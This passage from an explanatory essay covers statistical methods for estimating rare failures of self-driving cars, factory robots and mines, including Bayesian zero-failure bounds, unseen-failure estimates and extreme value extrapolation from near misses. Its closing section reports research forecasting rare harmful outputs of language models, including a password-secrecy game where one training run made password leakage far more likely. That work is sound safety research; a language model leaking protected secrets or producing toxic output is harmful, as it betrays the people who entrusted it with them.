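In their example, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, ε is a hundred times lower, and c is 95%. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the target is met needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. If θ is 95%, the formula requires no testing, so anyone reviewing such a claim should spend most of their time checking the basis for θ.

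If there has been one death, the same assumptions raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because Zhao and colleagues allow rates as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, and with one death the least favourable prior puts the 90% there. A death at that rate would be extremely unlikely, so seeing one shifts most of the belief to the dangerous rate. Raising the lowest allowed rate to 10⁻¹¹ would cut the requirement to about 0.7 billion miles. An assessor should therefore justify the lowest allowed rate as carefully as θ, although it makes no practical difference if there have been no deaths.

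Zhao and colleagues also warn that no single prior is the worst case for every question. The prior that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a limit can give too low a figure if an assessor reuses it to calculate the average failure rate.

Factory safety functions suit this method well. A designer can calculate the reliability of a switch, a relay and a motor drive from tests of those parts, which gives θ a reasonable basis. If the assessor is 90% confident that the gate stop has at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, then claiming 10⁻⁷ requires 8.3 million failure-free hours instead of 30 million. The thousand robots could complete those hours in about a year. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for cars, using a simple subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop to support the prior. On a street, though, stopping safely may depend on the same perception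 system that failed.

### When software updates break the record

All the formulas so far assume that the system stays the same. Chambers takes the strictest view in the thread, that claims based on safe operating hours become invalid "every time you change a line of code". One example in the thread is from July 2019, when a faulty firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. Similarly, Waymo's August 2025 update caused its cars to pass stopped school buses.

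Starting a new count with each version is the safest response, but a company could then check each version only for serious injuries, not for deaths. Waymo's crash file contained three versions in under a year, so a version might last four months and drive about 61 million miles at the pace of early 2026. With no serious-injury crashes in that time, the upper bound on their rate would be 0.049 per million miles, less than a quarter of the human benchmark. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 4.9 per 100 million miles, about four times the national rate.

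Keeping some credit for the old version requires an argument that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate what that belief is worth after 69 million miles without a death on the old version:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80%, the requirement is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design target but has no such direct belief about the new one. If the evidence behind the design target also applies to the new version, the assessor should use it.

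An assessor can check whether an update changed the failure rate by looking at how the failures divide between the periods before and after it. If the rate is constant, the probability that a given failure falls in a period equals that period's share of the exposure. Waymo's published figures imply three serious-injury crashes by December 2025 and no more by June 2026. The earlier period has 65% of the mileage in the four cities, so all three crashes would fall in it about 27% of the time (0.65³) if the rate had not changed. The half-year without a serious-injury crash is therefore weak evidence that the cars improved, and some police reports from those months may still be missing.

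A long downward trend in failures doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues point out that failures can become rarer on average even when individual updates make the system worse, and a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until the next failure.

For faults introduced by updates, the natural unit of exposure is the update. If 30 updates in a row have introduced no serious fault, the upper limit on the rate is about one bad update in ten, however many miles the cars drove in between. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 updates in a row without a serious fault. It therefore makes sense to release each update to a small part of the fleet first, so that a bad one affects few cars.

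### When failures come in clusters

An assessor can test whether failures are independent, as the Poisson model assumes, by counting them per day or per week. If they are independent and exposure is steady, the variance of these counts should be close to their average. A much larger variance under steady exposure indicates clustering.

Waymo's 24 recorded entries into closed freeway lanes and construction zones are too clustered to pass this kind of check. Treating them as independent gives an interval from 15 to 36 expected entries. The simplest correction, as with a citywide power cut, is to count each cluster once, which here means counting the days on which entries occurred. There were at most 12 such days, and a count of 12 gives an interval from 6 to 21 expected days. The upper end of this interval is 3.4 times the lower end, compared with 2.3 times for the first interval.

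A clean record is also weaker evidence when failures cluster. If failures come in groups of ten on average, seeing none in T limits the rate of groups to 3/T, so the failure rate could be as high as 30/T. Groups could easily be larger in a fleet with shared software.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds dependence between failures to conservative Bayesian inference. Its model has one probability that an operation fails and another that it fails when the previous one has just failed. An assessor can use the model to check how much a claim depends on assuming that failures are independent, which is more informative than just making the assumption.

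### When the operating conditions change

If the operator logs miles or hours by condition, a change in the mix of operating conditions will appear in the exposure records before it appears in the failures. The best response is to calculate a separate limit for each condition that might matter.

Suppose that 1% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, or 2.7 million miles, had been driven in heavy rain with no serious-injury crash. The upper bound on the rate in heavy rain would be 1.1 such crashes per million miles, about five times the human benchmark for all weather. Waymo's overall record would look excellent but would be almost no evidence that its cars are safe in heavy rain. Its average crash rate would therefore be a poor predictor of its rate in a rainier city.

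The calculation for a new software version also works for a new city, where "no worse" means that the new roads are no more dangerous than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops this approach for cases such as a car tested in autumn and winter and then used in spring and summer. An assessor may have good reasons to believe that spring and summer are no more dangerous, but has to state that belief and how strong it is, because the autumn and winter miles can't establish it.

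Reporting rules can also change. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, but kept the requirement if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Waymo dropped its comparison for crashes with any damage because, according to its release notes, no human benchmark has a threshold that differs by type of crash in this way. Someone who plotted all reported crashes per mile across that date could mistake the new rule for better driving, though a plot of injury crashes alone would be unaffected.

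These corrections are much easier to make if each failure is recorded in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by interrupting needlessly or by not interrupting when it should. If a log records only that four failures occurred, an assessor might make a seemingly cautious assumption about their types and still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The paper's example log therefore records the type of each failure, the software version, and conditions such as speed and weather.

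### Why a constant rate is easier to defend in a controlled environment

The operator of a controlled environment decides when most things change, so it can record the date of each change and start a new count from then. If neither the layout of a welding cell nor its controller program has changed for five years, the operator can reasonably use all five years as evidence. A taxi company can keep its software unchanged, but it can't control when the city around its cars changes.

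A controlled environment makes the assumption easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it holds. The published yearly incident rates at the Western Australian mine varied too widely to assume a constant rate, even if the hours used to calculate them are wrong. Wear can also change the rate. A gate switch may fail at a steady rate for years and then more often as it ages, so five years without a failure can't be used to estimate the rate in the sixth unless the factory replaces switches before they age. Someone may also tape down a switch without recording it.

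Pooling the 30 million hours from a thousand robots also assumes that all the cells have similar equipment, maintenance and rules for entry. A manufacturer can check this by comparing failure rates between sites, but if there have been no failures, it has to compare maintenance records and gate tests instead, and leave out any site that can't produce them.

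## Estimating how many kinds of failure have not been seen

Two machines can fail equally often even though one repeats a dozen familiar kinds of failure and the other keeps producing new kinds. An assessor could tell them apart from logs that record the kind of each failure. The two logs below are invented.

| | Factory log | Road log |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded (n) | 200 | 200 |
| Kinds seen | 12 | 90 |
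| Kinds seen exactly once (f₁) | 2 | 60 |
| Kinds seen exactly twice (f₂) | 2 | 15 |
| Estimated unseen share | 1% | 30% |
| Estimated number of kinds | about 13 | at least 210 |

### The chance that the next failure is new

The unseen share is the probability that the next failure is of a kind not yet in the log. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate it, which grew out of their work on breaking the Enigma codes:

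unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

This works because any failure in the log, had it happened last, would have been of a new kind only if no other failure in the log was of the same kind. That is true of 60 of the 200 failures in the road log, so the next failure has about a 30% chance of being of a new kind. In the factory log it is true of only two, which gives 1%.

Another 30 failures in the road log belong to kinds seen exactly twice. By the same reasoning, the next failure has a 15% chance of belonging to a kind seen once before. There is therefore nearly a 50% chance that engineers will have seen its kind at most once, which would give them little to base a repair on.

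Multiplying the unseen share by the failure rate gives the rate of failures of unseen kinds, which is f₁ divided by the exposure. If the road log covers 2 million miles, the rate is 60 failures per 2 million miles, or about one every 33,000 miles. This is the failure rate that would remain if engineers perfectly repaired all 90 kinds in the log.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n. For the road log this is 4 percentage points, so the unseen share is probably between 22% and 38%. For the factory log it is about 1 point, so the unseen share is probably below 4%. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the mean squared error is at most 0.618/n however the failures are spread across kinds, so the typical error for 200 failures is under 6 points.

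The estimate would be close to zero for the first of Koopman's two hypothetical vehicles and about 99% for the second, based on each vehicle's thousand failures.

### How many kinds there are at least

A formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984 gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds:

total kinds ≥ kinds seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose all the rare kinds are equally common, and each occurs λ times on average in a log of this length. Under the Poisson model, the numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so λ = 2f₂/f₁ and the number of unseen kinds is f₁/λ. In the road log, λ = 30/60 = 0.5, so there are 60/0.5 = 120 unseen kinds and 210 in total. In the factory log, λ is 2 and there is one unseen kind.

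The formula gives a lower bound, because differences in rarity among the rare kinds can only raise the expected number of unseen kinds. The road log's unseen 30% could consist of 120 kinds or 120,000 much rarer ones. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Complexity from Competition Experiments between Two Populations* (2013) similarly notes that any number of bird species could be too rare for anyone to realistically hope to observe them. The unseen share is therefore a more reliable figure than the total number of kinds.

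Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, tried both estimates on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. Each kind was a different path through the code of an image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives a lower bound of about 6,370 on the total. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the bound had fallen to 5,408. If the true total is 5,408, the earlier lower bound exceeded it by 18%.

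The likely reason is that this fuzzer reuses inputs that have led to new paths, so the probability of each path changes during the test. A company does something similar when it sends test cars back to places where they have failed. The failures found on those return trips are useful for repairs, but an assessor should leave them out of a log used for these estimates.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve shows how the number of kinds of failure seen grows as failures accumulate. Its slope at any point is the unseen share. The factory's curve is almost flat, rising by about one kind per 100 failures, while the road's is still rising by about 30 per 100.

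An assessor can extend the curve by m more failures. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen kinds, then

new kinds ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

This predicts that the next 200 failures will include about 47 new kinds on the road and one in the factory. Böhme notes that ecologists, who use the same methods to count species, normally advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

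In Böhme's own test, 8 of 11 forecasts of how much code the fuzzer would reach were within one percentage point. The largest error was in the forecast made ten minutes into the run. It was 71.7% for five minutes later, but the fuzzer had reached 83.3% by then. The number of kinds of failure could jump in a similar way if a taxi company started using freeways.

The time since the last new kind is a much less reliable guide. In Böhme's run, estimates based on it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. A better method is to close the list of kinds on a chosen date and then count how many later failures are not on it. If the next 300 failures are all of listed kinds, the zero-failure bound from the previous section gives 95% confidence that unseen kinds make up less than 1% of failures. This check works however many kinds there are.

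### How much driving covers a list of scenarios

Developers also want a complete list of the traffic scenarios a car can meet, such as another car cutting in, so that they can test each one. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a coupon collector's problem. The classic version is to work out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete a set.

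One method is to start with the known scenario types and their frequencies, add one hypothetical type with probability p, and simulate random draws until every type has come up. If the hypothetical type is the rarest, a 95% chance of seeing every type requires about 3,000 recorded scenarios when p is 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 when p is 1 in 10,000.

Finding every type with a probability of at least p takes about 3/p scenarios, as in the zero-failure bound. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a developer has recorded 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types. Finding every type with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 takes 46,561 scenarios at 99% confidence, so the developer can call the list complete down to that frequency. Finding types ten times rarer would take about ten times as much data.

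This argument applies to only one missing type, but a heavy tail could contain thousands. Suppose there are also 1,000 types with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, which together make up 1% of traffic. After 50,000 recorded scenarios, about 600 of these types would still be missing. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful here because it estimates the total probability of all the missing types.

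Hauer and colleagues found that the number of known types made little difference, since lists of 15 and 45 types needed almost the same amount of data. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, reached the opposite conclusion using drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort about 14,000 three-second scenes into categories, and ran it with three different numbers of categories:

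| Categories | Scenes needed (p = 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

By this criterion, the same recordings are complete if the developer uses 64 categories and incomplete with 128.

I think the two results are compatible, because the time needed to complete a list depends mostly on its rarest types, and finer lists have rarer types. In one of Hauer and colleagues' examples, a city with fifteen very rare types, completing the list took 46,007 scenarios, compared with about 3,000 in the other examples. Roßberg and colleagues also selected their scenes so that about two-thirds led to a lane change, so the frequencies in their data are not those of real traffic. They found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

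More data from the same place may not help. Hauer and colleagues point out that driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in mountains.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard that deals most directly with unseen situations. It covers cars that behave dangerously when nothing is broken, for example because the software misreads the car's surroundings. The standard divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they make the car behave hazardously (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024).

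Developers must evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and modify the car until the risk from them is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk meets a criterion "with sufficient confidence". Before release, they must also plan how to monitor the cars in use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this monitoring includes checking whether the estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

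According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), however, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for working out how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. The Good-Turing estimate could help with the probabilities, since it gives the combined probability of the unseen kinds.

But a kind of failure can be known before anyone has seen it, like the collision with a cyclist behind a delivery van. To allow for this, the assessor can count only the one-off failures that were not already on the developer's list of hazards. If 40 of the 60 one-off failures in the road log were on the list, the chance that the next failure is of a kind neither seen nor listed is about 20/200, or 10%.

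Even that figure measures only probability. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that risk also depends on how severe the harm is, so a developer should repeat the calculation for failures that could have injured someone.

### Few applications to real failures

No one appears to have published work applying the Good-Turing or Chao estimates to disengagement reports, crash reports or robot fault logs. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, suggest the "unseen species problem" as one way to ask whether all scenario categories are known, but don't try it.

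California's disengagement reports seem an obvious source of data for this estimate. A disengagement occurs when the system or the safety driver ends a test car's automated mode. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes several studies that classify the causes of disengagements, which is the first step in counting kinds of failure.

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis that found the reports very repetitive and often too vague to reconstruct what had happened. If companies describe different failures in the same stock phrases, f₁ will be too low. Zhao and colleagues point out that safety drivers sometimes take over when nothing dangerous has happened, for example because the ride is uncomfortable, so f₁ can also be too high.

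The Western Australian mine's record of driverless truck incidents seems more promising, because it is already sorted by hazard and includes incidents in which nobody was at risk. An assessor would need the number of incidents for each hazard and would have to make separate estimates for periods when the system was changing.

### How finely to define a kind

An assessor can get almost any unseen share by changing how finely the list divides failures. If a coarser list merged the road log's 60 one-off failures into 30 pairs, f₁ and the unseen share would both be zero. If a finer list also distinguished the street, the weather and the hour, all 200 failures might be unique, giving an unseen share of 100%.

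*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a milder version of this with data from body-worn motion sensors. It measures the share of the data in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Sorting the data by activity gives 14 states, adding the tilt of the sensor gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. That share rises each time, though the data stay the same.

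An unseen share therefore means little unless the assessor publishes the list of kinds and uses the same list for all logs being compared. The most useful level of detail is probably the one at which a single repair fixes a whole kind, because the number of kinds then equals the number of repairs needed. Engineers may not know in advance how much one repair will fix, so it makes sense to calculate the unseen share at two or three levels of detail and check whether the conclusion changes.

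Software could make the sorting more consistent. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes using language models to sort kitchen robot failures, car crashes and indoor navigation errors into categories. But the method is designed to find recurring failures, so it might put one-off failures into groups where they don't belong, which would make the estimate of the unseen share too low.

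### New kinds and failed repairs

All of these estimates assume that the probability of each kind of failure stays the same, but software updates and new roads can add kinds. A discovery curve can help an assessor notice when this happens. The forecast for the road log was 47 new kinds in the next 200 failures, and there would be about 60 even if discovery did not slow down. If 90 appear, something has probably changed, and the assessor should start a new log from the date of the change.

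Failures with a shared cause also distort the estimate if the assessor counts them separately. For example, if a power cut stopped 20 cars, the assessor would record that kind of failure as seen 20 times instead of once.

Engineers may find a kind of failure and still not fix it, as Waymo's school bus update showed. If they successfully repaired every kind in the road log, 30% of failures would remain, and if half of the repairs failed, about 65% would. For the factory, the figures are 1% and about 50%. Once engineers have tried to repair the known kinds, most of the factory's remaining failures are therefore likely to come from repairs that didn't work.

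Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend treating finding failures and repairing them as separate tasks, and an assessor can also measure them separately. A discovery curve of the kinds of failure that Mobileye's Meteor has found would be a good test of their claim that the long tail is "enumerable". To check a repair, the assessor can record its date and count how often the same failure has happened since. If it hasn't happened again, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on how common it still is.

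### Failures missing from the log

Developers usually keep the logs, and they may leave failures out. If they miss failures at random, the log is a smaller sample, and the estimates still work. Leaving out mainly one-off failures distorts the estimates much more, because both depend on the number of one-offs. Suppose staff dismissed half of the road log's 60 one-off failures as flukes and never recorded them. The estimated unseen share would fall from 30% to 18%, and the estimated number of kinds from 210 to 90.

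The filings for Waymo's six recalls list 54 events. Two of the six kinds of failure have only one event each, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 2/54, or about 4%. This is almost certainly too low, because a failure that has happened only once is much less likely to lead to a recall. Confidentiality rules can also lower the estimate, as in Layne's data on robot deaths.

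An assessor can check a developer's log against failures recorded by someone else, such as the police or a school district. If outsiders recorded 20 failures and the log contains 15 of them, the log probably captures about three-quarters of the failures that outsiders can see. If the missing five are all of kinds that the log doesn't contain, the developer's estimate of the unseen share is probably too low.

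## Extrapolating from near misses to failures

Near misses are much more common than serious failures. A near miss is an event that came close to harm by a stated measure, such as a car coming within 1.5 seconds of hitting another before it brakes. If near misses become rarer in a regular way as they get closer to contact, an assessor can extend the pattern to estimate how often contact should happen, even from a test with no crashes.

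### How the extrapolation works

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a dataset. According to *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022), civil engineers were the first to apply it, to work out what a structure must withstand over a long period.

The assessor first needs a measure of closeness with a definite value at which harm occurs. Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed, and it reaches zero on contact. The assessor then chooses a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and records the closest moment of every encounter that goes below it. If the threshold is strict enough, the amounts by which these encounters pass it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. After fitting this distribution to the data, the assessor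 can read off the chance that a near miss goes all the way to contact:

P(contact) = (1 + ξ × d / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here d is the distance from the threshold to contact, 1.5 seconds in this example. The scale σ describes how quickly near misses become rarer beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how that decline changes closer to contact. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−d/σ), and each equal step towards contact removes the same proportion of the remaining events. If ξ is positive, the decline slows down, so extreme events are more common. If ξ is negative, the decline speeds up, and no event can go further than σ/|ξ| beyond the threshold.

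Multiplying P(contact) by the number of near misses per mile gives the crash rate. The method assumes that near misses are independent and that conditions stay the same, as the Poisson model does.

### A small change in shape

Suppose the scale is 0.15 seconds and a fleet has one near miss per 1,000 miles.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Average miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
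| +0.1 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0 | about 1 in 22,000 | 22 million |
| −0.1 | nil | no crash ever |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in the data. Out of 100 near misses, about 16, 14 or 11 respectively would get closer than 1.2 seconds, and chance alone could easily produce this difference. If the shape estimated from 400 near misses were zero, the standard large-sample formula would give it a 95% interval from about −0.1 to +0.1, which includes every shape in the table. Estimating the chance of a crash to within a factor of two would take roughly 13,600 near misses.

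A threshold that is too lenient includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern, and one that is too strict leaves too little data. The usual compromise, which Åsljung describes, is to use the most lenient threshold at which the distribution still fits well. As a check, the estimated shape should stay about the same when the assessor makes the threshold slightly stricter.

Choosing the threshold for an extreme encounter still takes judgement, and *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) warns that an arbitrary choice can bias the crash estimate. It instead fits one distribution to ordinary encounters and a generalised Pareto distribution to extreme ones, and estimates the boundary between them along with the model's other parameters. Of five such models for three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, the one with a lognormal distribution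 for ordinary encounters estimated crashes most accurately.

### Choosing a measure of closeness

Two cars can have the same time to collision even though only one of them can brake in time. Suppose one car is 10 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, while another is 20 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second. Both are one second from a collision, but the first must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid it and the second at 10 m/s². If the second car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it will crash unless it can steer away.

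The brake threat number captures this difference by dividing the braking a car needs by the most it can achieve. The two cars score 0.63 and 1.25, and a score above 1 means braking can't prevent the crash. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of measure significantly changed the conclusions from the same data. Åsljung concludes in a thesis that measures based on the point of no escape, such as the brake threat number, work best.

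The way a threat measure is calculated still matters. In simulations of another car cutting in, Åsljung found that a brake threat number calculated by assuming constant acceleration produced four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from the cars' actual motion.

### Forecasts compared with crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko published an early test of the method, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, in 2006. They used eight hours of video from each of twelve junctions with traffic lights in Indiana to measure post-encroachment time, the time between one car leaving a spot and a car from the crossing road reaching it. They fitted a closely related extreme value distribution to the shortest times from each 15-minute period and used it to estimate how many daytime right-angle crashes to expect in four years. They then compared the estimates with crash records from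 1997 to 2000. The table shows six of the junctions.

| Recorded crashes | Forecast | 95% interval of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 |
| 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 to 657 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 to 169 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 to 253 |

At nine of the twelve junctions, the recorded number of crashes was within the forecast's interval, but most of the intervals were so wide that this is weak evidence of accuracy. Six forecasts were effectively zero, yet five of those six junctions had a total of 16 crashes. All six had an estimated shape of −0.33 or lower, which is the same problem as in the last row of the earlier example. The forecast of 387 came from a junction where queues often blocked the crossing, and slow cars in a queue produce very short gaps without much danger.

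Songchitruksa and Tarko found a correlation of 0.93 between forecasts and crashes when they left out one junction. The correlation falls to about 0.64 when the junction with 18 crashes is also left out. They blamed the short observation period for the wide intervals, and calculated from a simulation that a few weeks of video would give estimates about as precise as those from three years of crash records.

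*Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used much more data, from a 250,000 km field test. The method was intended for automated vehicles, but people drove the cars in the test. The estimated rate of rear-end collisions was "reasonable" compared with crash statistics. One of the fits, which used only the few most extreme events, implied that these drivers were much safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their training as test drivers, which is plausible, but general crash statistics can't confirm it because they don't show how often these particular drivers would crash.

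*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) simulated the weekday morning peak at five junctions in Leeds and compared the results with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. The study used two simulators, one with drivers that followed simple rules and one with drivers controlled by a machine-learning model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. Extrapolating from near misses in the machine-learning simulator gave forecasts in line with the crash records, while the rule-based simulator gave no meaningful forecasts. Counting the crashes in the machine-learning simulator also worked poorly, so its near misses were more realistic than its crashes.

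However, agreement with so few crashes is a weak test, because a junction that had three crashes in three years could have a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a year.

Other researchers have since used data from automated vehicles and larger fleets. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used automated vehicles' sensor data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars and calculated an average time between failures, with confidence intervals. These intervals account for uncertainty in the fit, but not for the possibility that the extrapolation is wrong.

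A stricter test would be to publish the forecast first and then compare it with the number of crashes that follow. Waymo's fleet is large enough for this. At its current injury-crash rate, the fleet would have about 67 such crashes in 100 million miles, enough to measure the rate to within about 25%. An assessor could forecast that number from near misses in the preceding few million miles, if Waymo released the data.

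### When crashes have other causes

Extrapolation works only if a crash is a near miss that went a little further. According to *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), some researchers believe that near misses and crashes are mutually exclusive, while others think that a near miss becomes a crash when nobody takes evasive action. The paper also cites an estimate that distraction causes 30% of police-reported crashes in the United States. A distracted driver may hit a stationary car without braking, so thousands of near misses by drivers who braked late would be little help in estimating how often drivers fail to look.

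Similarly, an automated car's software can't record a near miss with an obstacle it doesn't detect. Waymo's cars hit some gates and chains, possibly because their software didn't detect them.

Suppose near misses imply one crash per 22 million miles, but undetected objects cause another crash every 5 million miles without any warning. The true rate is then about one crash per 4 million miles, over five times the forecast. Recording more near misses would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error. To avoid it, the assessor should measure closeness with a separate sensor or check the logs afterwards for objects the software missed.

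The same gap can affect tests of a single driving task. *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* used a small set of test-track data and found that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is extremely unlikely to cause a rear-end crash in normal following. That result doesn't cover sudden obstacles or sensor faults, which may be what would cause such a crash.

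*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) raises a different objection, that countless encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely. It concludes that near-miss measures can rank risks but can't reliably give their absolute size. Extreme value theory allows for safe endings, since it estimates what share of near misses become crashes. The Indiana results still support the paper's conclusion, because the forecasts roughly tracked which junctions were more dangerous but were often badly wrong about the number of crashes.

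How much this matters depends on what the assessor wants to know. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which studies hard braking as a sign of crash risk on road segments, notes that the validity of such measures depends on whether they lead to the same conclusions as crash data. A city choosing which junction to rebuild only has to rank the junctions correctly by risk. A fleet operator can use near misses as an early warning, and in Åsljung's simulations, a monitor based on them stopped unsafe software much sooner than one that waited for crashes. Showing that a fleet has fewer than one death per 100 million miles requires an accurate estimate of the death rate, and the evidence that near misses can provide one is still weak.

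An assessor can make such a claim safer by separating failures that normally produce near misses from those that don't. Extrapolation gives an upper limit for the first group. If no failure in the second group has happened, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit for that group too. Adding the two limits gives a cautious total. The assessor should also compare the forecast with the crash record. If the forecast is one crash per million miles, a fleet would have less than a 1% chance of driving 5 million miles without a crash.

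### Equivalent measures in factories and mines

Åsljung writes that the method can also apply to failures other than collisions between cars, if there is a suitable measure of closeness to failure. For example, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* mentions that Stellet and colleagues adapted it to emergency intervention systems with an "intervention proximity metric".

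Factories can record protective stops, in which a robot halts because someone has come too close. To extrapolate from these stops to injuries, a factory needs to know how close each one came to an injury, as well as how many there were. It can measure closeness by the distance left between the person and the arm when the arm came to rest. For robots that work beside people and may touch them, the equivalent measure is the force of each contact as a share of the force that would cause an injury. In a mine, the operator could record how far a driverless truck was from another vehicle when it stopped. The Western Australian mine's 135 detections of a possible collision would be much more informative with these distances.

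Distance is a poor measure during maintenance, when many of the recorded robot deaths happened, because a technician can safely touch an arm that is securely switched off. Post-encroachment time would work better. Here it would be the time between a person leaving the arm's reach and the arm moving through the space where the person was. A technician who steps out two seconds before a restart has had a near miss, even if the robot followed its program exactly.

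Results from road junctions don't validate any of these measures. To validate them, an operator would have to compare its own forecasts with later events. Injuries are usually too rare for that, but the operator could use contacts that hurt nobody as the outcome instead.

A well-protected cell may have too few near misses to fit the distribution. Songchitruksa and Tarko dropped four junctions because each had fewer than 30 short gaps in eight hours. As on the road, failures may also have different causes from the near misses. We can't estimate how often someone will tape down the gate switch from distances measured when the protective stop worked. Gate tests and inspections are better evidence for that.

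### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Language model developers may test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to people who will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to this difference in scale. It measures how close a prompt comes to causing a failure by the probability that the prompt produces a particular harmful response. Developers can calculate this probability even if the response never appears in testing.

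The method converts each probability into a score and takes the ten highest. It then plots the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each score, fits a straight line, and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use. Fitting a straight line fixes the shape ξ at zero. Jones and colleagues found that this method predicted how often behaviours absent from the test prompts would occur. Forecasts from a lognormal distribution were much worse, because moderate errors in the most extreme scores produced huge errors in the predicted frequency.

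Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got less encouraging results with real user prompts marked as toxic. They tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, possibly because the test prompts lack a rare and dangerous kind. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion in use will include about 100.

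To solve this, they retrain the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group for making the forecast and a larger one that represents real use, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2.

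This training needs a safeguard against making the model worse. In one run without it, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on the kinds of prompts used in training, so a kind of prompt that nobody has collected could still produce a failure far worse than forecast.

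## Estimating rare failures by simulation

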